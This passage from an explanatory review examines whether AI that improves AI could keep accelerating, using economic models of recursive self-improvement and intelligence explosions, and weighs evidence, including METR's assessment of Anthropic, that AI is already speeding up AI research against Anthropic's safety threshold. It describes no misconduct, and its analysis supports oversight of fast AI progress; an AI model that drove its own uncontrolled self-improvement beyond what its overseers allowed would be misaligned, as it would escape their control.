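One critic, Cindy Wu, objects that the difficult part of AI research is deciding what to measure. If a score is a poor guide to ability, a system can raise it efficiently without becoming more capable. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. That measure has worked well for pretraining, but it does not reward a model for learning on the job, and his video game test is only a suggestion so far. His reply to Ord is convincing where AI companies already know what they want to improve, but weaker for abilities that nobody has found a good way to measure.

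### Why nobody can date a replacement

Additions to present AI systems tend to affect trends that researchers already track. Training in long reasoning, for example, built on the pretrained network and made scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise faster. A forecaster who thinks additions will be enough can extend these trends, although their slopes may change.

Forecasters have no trend to extend when predicting a replacement. Genewein and colleagues mention several candidates, including chips that imitate neurons, analogue computing and pretraining by reinforcement learning, but nobody knows which of them, if any, would work at the scale of today's models. To predict when the discovery will come, a forecaster would have to know how many attempts will fail first, which depends on what the discovery turns out to be. Genewein and colleagues consider such predictions nearly impossible. They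 expect a replacement to come mainly in response to additions reaching their limit, and nobody knows when that will happen. If Douglas is right about the transformer, even a forecaster who had known all its parts in 2015 could not have said whether someone would combine them that year or two years later.

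## When AI that improves AI would keep accelerating

The last of the four routes in the DeepMind study is recursive self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it as a loop in which AI systems add to the workforce that does AI research, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which then add to the workforce again.

Chip design already has a loop like this, since engineers use computers to design better computer chips. Yet the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace. Progress keeps speeding up only if the loop is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the loop must be for AI to undergo self-sustaining acceleration, where progress would keep speeding up even if the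 number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing.

### The Jones model

They start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it treats algorithmic efficiency as the stock of knowledge and gives the rate at which researchers add to it:

yearly gain in efficiency = constant × (research effort)^λ × (efficiency)^(1 − β)

The exponent λ is usually below one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the yearly gain by only 52 per cent. The other constant, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

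The exponent on efficiency, 1 − β, is an elasticity. If it is 0.8, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes the yearly gain 0.8 per cent larger. The gain has then grown by less than efficiency itself, so the growth rate has fallen. With research effort fixed:

growth rate ∝ (efficiency)^(elasticity − 1)

Growth slows down if the elasticity is below one and accelerates if it is above one. At exactly one, the growth rate stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the growth rate is about 0.63 of its old value at an elasticity of 0.8, and about 1.58 times its old value at 1.2. If efficiency was tripling every year at the start, it would then only double every year in the first case but grow 5.7-fold a year in the second. The difference widens with each further tenfold gain:

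| Elasticity | Time for the first tenfold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.7 years | 4.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.0 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

At 1.2, the times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to only about four and a half years, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects this to happen. Some limit would stop the process first, but the formula could still describe a large part of the rise well.

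Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Growth can accelerate for ever without reaching infinity at any date. In one of Ord's examples, efficiency rises at a rate proportional to efficiency multiplied by its logarithm. Each tenfold gain in efficiency then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, rather than multiplying it by a fixed factor. In suitable units, efficiency would go from 10 to about 520 after one period, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three, but it would always remain finite.

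### The loop through AI

In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found elasticities well below one, so existing knowledge alone does not sustain acceleration. Jones's model has only human researchers, however. Cunningham and colleagues add a path through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds further improvements faster. Multiplying the elasticities along this path gives its strength, and adding the direct effect gives the total:

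total elasticity = direct effect of efficiency on research gains + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of capability on research gains)

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent increase in capability raises the yearly efficiency gain by 0.35 per cent, the indirect effect through AI is 0.7. The total is 1.1, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although neither effect would be enough by itself.

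Nobody can measure all these elasticities directly. To get closer to available data, the paper combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity called research effort. It then rearranges the requirement that the total elasticity exceed one:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

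The return to research, λ/β in Jones's notation, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort is permanently 1 per cent higher. When growth is steady, it also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers can therefore use the record of human research to predict what AIs doing research would achieve, provided that humans and AIs face the same increase in difficulty.

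### Fifteen per cent per point

The response of capability to efficiency is the best measured of the three factors. In Epoch AI's data, a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points for each log unit (a factor of about 2.7) of training compute, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as tripling compute, so they use 6.5 points per log unit for efficiency too.

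They set the return to research at one, because efficiency has roughly tripled every year while the leading companies' staff and the supply of AI chips have also grown about threefold. They have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how strong the response would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

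The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's own staff put the uplift from Claude at about fourfold. Spread evenly over 16 points, that comes to:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

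If the gain is 9 per cent per point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56. It would have reached one only if the uplift had been nearly twelvefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only labour, and research needs chips too. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If labour has the same weight in research effort, a fourfold labour uplift raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per ECI point.

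However, an average over 16 points can hide a steep recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the uplift had reached only 1.15-fold after the first eight points and fourfold after all 16, the later gain would be almost 16 per cent per point, just over the threshold.

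### Whether the return to research is really one

The threshold depends just as much on the assumed return to research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional way to judge this return, which is to compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If algorithms have improved faster, returns are high enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research.

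The growth of algorithmic efficiency is itself in dispute, however. The figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues and covers only pretraining, whereas ECI scores also reflect the training that follows. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process, and one of 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scale. If research effort tripled each year, these rates would imply:

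| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest rate, tenfold a year, the rough estimate of 9 per cent would already be above the threshold. But that rate is hard to reconcile with the index. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, which at 6.5 points per log unit corresponds to 8.6-fold growth in effective compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, better algorithms contributed a factor of only about 1.7. The return to research would then be about 0.5, and each point would have to raise productivity by 31 per cent for progress to keep accelerating. Algorithms could have contributed more if the training compute of leading models has grown more slowly since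 2024, but companies have published little about it.

Research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues assume that running these models was still a small part of total effort. If it was not, effort is growing faster than they allow for. In addition, the ratio of the two growth rates equals the return to research only while efficiency grows steadily, so it would become a less reliable estimate of that return when an acceleration began.

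The figure of 6.5 has its own weakness. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme case, once algorithms made full use of the available training compute, capability would stop rising until the company obtained more. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. With a fixed supply, they might find methods that suit smaller runs.

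These uncertainties are much larger than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent, so the calculation is weak evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in 2026. It is almost no help in predicting when that might change.

### Full automation and the threshold

Even fully automated AI research can slow down, so machines being able to design better machines than people can does not guarantee the explosion Good expected. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a simple model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

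Suppose a set of chips can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress slows even though no person is holding it up. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then just over one, and efficiency in this model becomes infinite after eight months.

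Real research does not come in equal papers, so Forethought uses a more general measure, r. This is the number of times software capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software capacity takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

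When research effort has been growing steadily, r equals the return to research. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so the other two factors in the three-factor condition multiply to one. Forethought's condition that r exceed one is therefore a special case of the three-factor condition. In Jones's formula, research effort becomes chips multiplied by efficiency, which raises the exponent on efficiency from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6, the exponent is 1.2 when β is 0.4 and 0.8 when β is 0.8.

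By this test, a fully automated company with a return to research of exactly one would be on the boundary and would grow at a steady exponential rate. The model counts only how many AI researchers the chips can run and leaves out any increase in the researchers' intelligence, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats such a model as something like a lower bound. Forethought's best guess for r was about 1 to 4, which it reduced to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not keep expanding their experiments. The reduced range runs from well below the threshold to well above it.

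Even without self-sustaining acceleration, full automation could make progress much faster. Forethought expects that a company could soon run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and that this might cut the doubling time for software from about six months to one or two. The workforce estimate assumes that each copy can match a top researcher at reasonable cost, which may not be true of the first such systems. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year before progress slowed considerably.

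Self-sustaining acceleration does not require full automation either. People can still do part of the work, because the condition depends on how much each further gain in capability adds to research. On the paper's other assumptions, a company would pass the threshold if each ECI point made its whole research process 20 per cent more productive, even if staff still chose and approved every experiment. It could fall back below the threshold if AI proposed more experiments than the staff had time to review.

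### How much of an improvement comes back

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, takes account of such losses directly. The paper borrows an idea from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Its equivalent for AI research is:

reproduction number = potential gain in research productivity × share that survives development / increase in research difficulty

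Suppose a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 10 per cent, but failed tests and delays in adopting the results leave only 60 per cent of that benefit. If the same improvement makes further progress 5 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 10 × 0.6 / 5, or 1.2, and each improvement leads to a larger one. If only 40 per cent of the benefit remains, the number is 0.8 and each improvement leads to a smaller one.

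The surviving share can be high without full autonomy if a company's staff test and adopt the AI's ideas efficiently. A fully autonomous system can still lose most of the benefit if its ideas fail their tests or never reach the next model. The threshold therefore isn't a fixed level of intelligence, and two companies with equally capable AI could be on opposite sides of it.

Feedback can shorten the time from AGI to ASI even when it never becomes self-sustaining. Burtsev simulates a world in which research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of current methods. Without feedback, ASI arrives 72 years after AGI. With weak feedback, the reproduction number stays below one, but the interval shrinks to 53 years. When the number rises slightly above one for a time, the interval is 12 years, and with the strongest feedback it is less than six months. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate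 different outcomes and set the baseline to put AGI in 2050, in line with some expert surveys, so the results are not forecasts. They are more useful for showing that a modest change in feedback can affect the time from AGI to ASI much more than the arrival of AGI.

### Temporary spurts

Acceleration that sustains itself today can stop later, because the elasticities change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development more than others, and show how this unevenness produces growth spurts.

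Suppose training a model has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, which raises overall efficiency by 82 per cent. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total to 50.5 units and raises overall efficiency by just 9 per cent. The other stage still needs its 50 units however much the AI-assisted stage improves, so progress stalls until AI can improve both.

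A spurt can also end because a method reaches its limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less in designing new kinds of network. AI could also accelerate only in narrow skills, such as improving algorithms, and advance more slowly in other fields.

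AI research could go through several bursts of acceleration. In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number falls as AI approaches the limit of a research approach, but rises again when a discovery moves that limit further away. Each burst would end when researchers had used up what the latest discovery made possible. A forecaster would have to predict the discoveries to predict the number of bursts.

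### Several loops at once

A company can't make its chips faster by improving its software, but AI can also help the engineers who design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in either software or chips speeds up further progress in that sector by 0.7 per cent and in the other by 0.4 per cent. Neither sector could sustain an acceleration by itself, because 0.7 is below one. But when both improve by 1 per cent, each one's rate of progress rises by 1.1 per cent, so together they accelerate. For sectors with unequal links, the model puts all these elasticities in a matrix, and progress keeps accelerating if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the feedback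 loops, exceeds one.

Davidson and colleagues also include an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The result holds with bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which nobody has achieved yet.

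Forethought reaches a more tentative conclusion partly because it assumes hardware stays fixed. It agrees that an intelligence explosion is more likely if chips keep improving. The assumption is still useful for judging how fast AI could progress, because a company can change its software much sooner than manufacturers can build new chip factories.

Loops can also connect organisations. In Burtsev's model, several companies may each have a reproduction number below one while the industry's is above one, because each company's discoveries help the others. In one simulation, an open group of companies that share a lot gets from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, while closed laboratories that share little take 6.1 years, even though the open group puts in a fifth less research effort. The values are again illustrative, but the mechanism implies that an acceleration in the industry might not show up in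 measurements from a single company.

Better algorithms for running models may add another feedback loop within a company, since the company can then do more research with the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues find that this loop could be enough to sustain acceleration when training improvements alone are not. They consider it weak at present, because in METR's tests, agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars spent.

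### Fast progress and accelerating progress

AI progress can be fast without a self-sustaining loop. If a company doubles its staff and compute, AI may improve much faster even though each improvement helps no more than before to produce the next. In Burtsev's basic model, more resources speed up progress but leave the reproduction number the same. Conversely, an acceleration that has only just become self-sustaining may be too slow to notice at first, particularly if each new model takes months to build and put to use.

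A steep rise in benchmark scores is therefore not enough to identify self-sustaining acceleration. A more direct test would measure how much research improves with each new model while researchers and chips stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials of the productivity gained from extra capability. For example, a company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare the difference in the teams' results with the difference in the models' ECI scores. If the research gain per ECI point kept rising from one generation to the next, the company would have some warning before acceleration became self-sustaining.

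## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence so far comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast the company's models are improving now with how fast they improved before, and estimates how much of the difference is due to AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

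Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the visit. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

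METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, which includes models the company has not released. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

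When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

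Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it. Readers can dispute the 1.9 because it comes from a published graph, but they have to take the share due to AI largely on trust.

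Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The new rate exceeds the old one by 0.9, and 80 per cent of that excess gives:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

On the same figures, Anthropic would have sped up only about 1.2-fold without AI.

### Labour uplift and overall progress

If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, it must be making the researchers themselves much more than 1.7 times as fast, because AI progress also depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt's model, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, shows how large the difference can be. It first combines labour and experimental compute, each measured against what the company would otherwise have had:

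pace of algorithmic progress = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so:

pace of overall progress = 2/3 × (pace of algorithmic progress) + 1/3

With unchanged compute, a fourfold labour uplift makes algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast and makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Matching the AI Futures figure of 1.7 for overall progress would take an uplift of just under four.

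Greenblatt defines a fourfold uplift as a gain worth as much as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, but without AI. This is worth far more than hiring four times as many people. It also differs from finishing last week's tasks in a quarter of the time, because people with AI take on minor tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the labour uplift would have to be the square of that, or a factor of four to nine. The uplift would then have to keep growing as research gets harder, and she thinks Anthropic may need an uplift of about ten after several months.

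In April 2026, Anthropic itself gave a far higher estimate, saying that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported.

| Estimate | Labour uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt understands its model | About 8 |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 at first, about 10 after several months |
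| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 |

Greenblatt is very sceptical of the last figure. In his model, a 40-fold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. He suspects that Anthropic's survey mostly captured a general impression. If so, its "fourfold" was not an uplift of four as he defines it.

### The companies' measurements

Anthropic measures several parts of its research directly. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopts. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

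Anthropic's most quoted figure is for code per engineer, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what eight times the code might mean for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic formula then gives an uplift of:

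8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result hardly changes if code and other work are poor substitutes for each other. If other work had been a strict bottleneck, researchers could have used at most twice as much code, however fast AI wrote it. They produced eight times as much, which would have made no sense if the extra code had been worthless.

The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code still represents as much work as it used to. An earlier METR experiment suggested that developers using AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for the same work, though the estimate was rough. Adjusting for that leaves 4.4 times as much code, from which Kwa's more detailed model gives an uplift of about two. His central estimate is 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa's estimate excludes any help AI gives with other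 work, and it predates the models Anthropic was using by October.

OpenAI has published measurements too. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how much the agents run, which may be very different from how much they contribute. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than such figures suggest. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

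*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. This unevenness limits how much they speed up research overall. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents.

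### What researchers say about their own productivity

Researchers' own estimates are the highest. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in which Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work. The reported speedup reached twelvefold in October 2026, compared with fourfold in the March survey. Cotra notes that twelvefold is close to her estimate of the speedup needed to double the pace of progress. In Greenblatt's simpler model, which leaves out the growing difficulty of research, it would make progress almost three times as fast.

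METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey showed little because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

METR's own experiments have also shown how wrong such estimates can be. In early 2025, it gave open-source developers a set of tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but METR (2026) reports that they took 19 per cent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

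METR believes AI tools had probably begun to speed developers up by early 2026, but its second experiment failed to show by how much. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so the people and tasks that remained were not typical. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how much AI speeds developers up now, but it is still a good reason to distrust polls that ask people to estimate their own speedup.

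### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI were speeding up research on algorithms in general, public records should show it. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the rate of discovery in computer security, mathematics and algorithms.

Security had changed most. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. For the encryption software OpenSSL, the number rose from six to 39 by early August. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, though Cunningham and Rush found this harder to measure. The largest proofs came later in the year.

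Seven measures of algorithmic progress showed no clear acceleration. One was nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. AI had made five contributions, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement. Stockfish, a chess program, kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year from better software, with none of the gains credited to AI.

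This is some evidence against the view that AI is speeding up AI research, because that research is supposed to produce better algorithms. However, AI companies have good commercial reasons to keep such discoveries secret, and they have stronger models than the public does and can run them on far more chips. Cunningham and Rush add that security may have sped up partly because people have spent so much on using AI to find vulnerabilities. The public record doesn't support METR's conclusion, but it can't rule out an acceleration inside Anthropic.

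### Other explanations for the acceleration

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but later came to doubt that AI explained most of the acceleration. He points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but did not rule out experimental compute. If Anthropic has twice as much experimental compute as the earlier trend would have given it, Greenblatt's model gives:

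2/3 × 2^0.45 + 1/3 ≈ 1.24

Progress would be 24 per cent faster even without help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers are becoming more productive should give them more chips. He expects experimental compute to be about as important as AI.

Experimental compute is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration, though. In the same model, it would have to be 6.7 times its trend level to account for METR's figure of 1.9 by itself. If it were double its trend level, the labour uplift needed would fall from 4.7 to 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate. The acceleration would then be real, and AI would still be a large part of it, but explaining it would not require the twelvefold figure from the polls.

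The two causes are also hard to separate. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, some of the benefit of those chips is due to AI. METR had internal data that may be relevant, but its reasons for the 80 per cent figure are redacted.

Anthropic's acceleration may also have come from a change in training. Epoch AI reports that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the writer nostalgebraist argues that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models began improving faster, by a similar factor, only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later. That would also help to explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 with all developers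 included, since the earlier rate would already contain OpenAI's acceleration.

METR accepts that something like this may have happened in late 2025, and attributes only the current acceleration mainly to AI. But OpenAI's faster pace continued long after the change that seems to have started it, so Anthropic's continued rapid improvement doesn't show that AI has become the main cause.

The shape of the graph can also be disputed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, plus growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80 per cent of that smaller increase, it would have made growth about 1.5 times as fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that some of Mythos's lead might come from its being larger than earlier Claude models, in which case growth could slow again. But a jump alone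 no longer fits the data well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind. Many observers thought it had fallen behind, but its new Gemini models score very well. The research-automation results it published for Gemini 4 look to him more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If help from AI were decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have struggled to catch up. He accepts that Anthropic may still be ahead internally. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower already knows which kinds of methods work.

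Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if extra research effort from AI does not explain the faster progress, then each unit of effort must be yielding more progress than people thought, for instance because of reinforcement learning. This higher yield would also strengthen the feedback loop once AI does more of the research.

### Whether the reported uplifts are believable

Tadepalli's other objection is that large uplifts imply absurd trade-offs. In an earlier article he had used a sevenfold uplift, well below the twelve in the polls. Suppose Anthropic could either keep its AI and a fraction c of its experimental compute, or keep all the compute and lose the AI. In Greenblatt's model, the two are equally good when:

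7^0.55 × c^0.45 = 1

This gives c ≈ 0.09, which implies that Anthropic should be willing to lose 91 per cent of its experimental compute to keep its AI. A similar calculation implies that it should prefer dismissing 98 per cent of its researchers to giving up frontier models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

OpenAI asked its own researchers almost this question. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. For compute, the same formula gives an uplift of:

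0.7^(−0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.3

The answer about headcount implies about the same uplift, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is only slightly higher. He also suspects that people give larger answers when asked for multiples, since those who report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they were 1,100 per cent more productive.

But the OpenAI question compared two AI models, so the answers exclude the speedup GPT-5.2 already provided. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup over working without AI would be about twofold. The answers are also self-reports from a different company, and researchers have no more practice at judging the value of swapping one model for another than at estimating a speedup multiple.

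The size of the absurd trade also depends on the exponents, which Greenblatt is unsure about. He considers 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute somewhat plausible. With those values, a sevenfold uplift would be worth giving up 57 per cent of the compute, which is much easier to believe. Labour would matter less to progress, but the uplift would still make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

Tadepalli's argument is therefore strong against taking the polls literally, but weaker against METR's estimate, which doesn't depend on them. A three- to fourfold uplift, with some extra experimental compute, would be enough to produce most of what METR measured, before allowing for research getting harder.

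### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has committed to watching for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It defines this threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from more compute or other inputs.

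Anthropic's public position has moved towards the threshold within a few months. In April it said it was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. In its August risk report it called its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its models scored too high on its most concrete tests for further improvement to show. By early November, it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

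The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was an acceleration factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

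METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the review and was speaking for herself, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

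The disagreement is partly about what has to double. If overall progress has to double, METR's best estimate of "about twice" meets the first condition, and its guess of 80 per cent makes AI a plausible cause. If AI has to double the pace by itself, as Anthropic's wording in April implied, then 1.7 is not enough. The baseline matters too, because METR compared recent progress with the average since March 2024, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. Since the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, the company could meet the first condition before its index shows one.

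## Diminishing returns, experiments and waiting time

If AI did all the thinking in AI research, a company could add automated researchers as fast as it could get chips to run them. Its progress might still slow down, because each discovery may take more work than the last, researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and some steps cannot start until others have finished.

### Ideas that get harder to find

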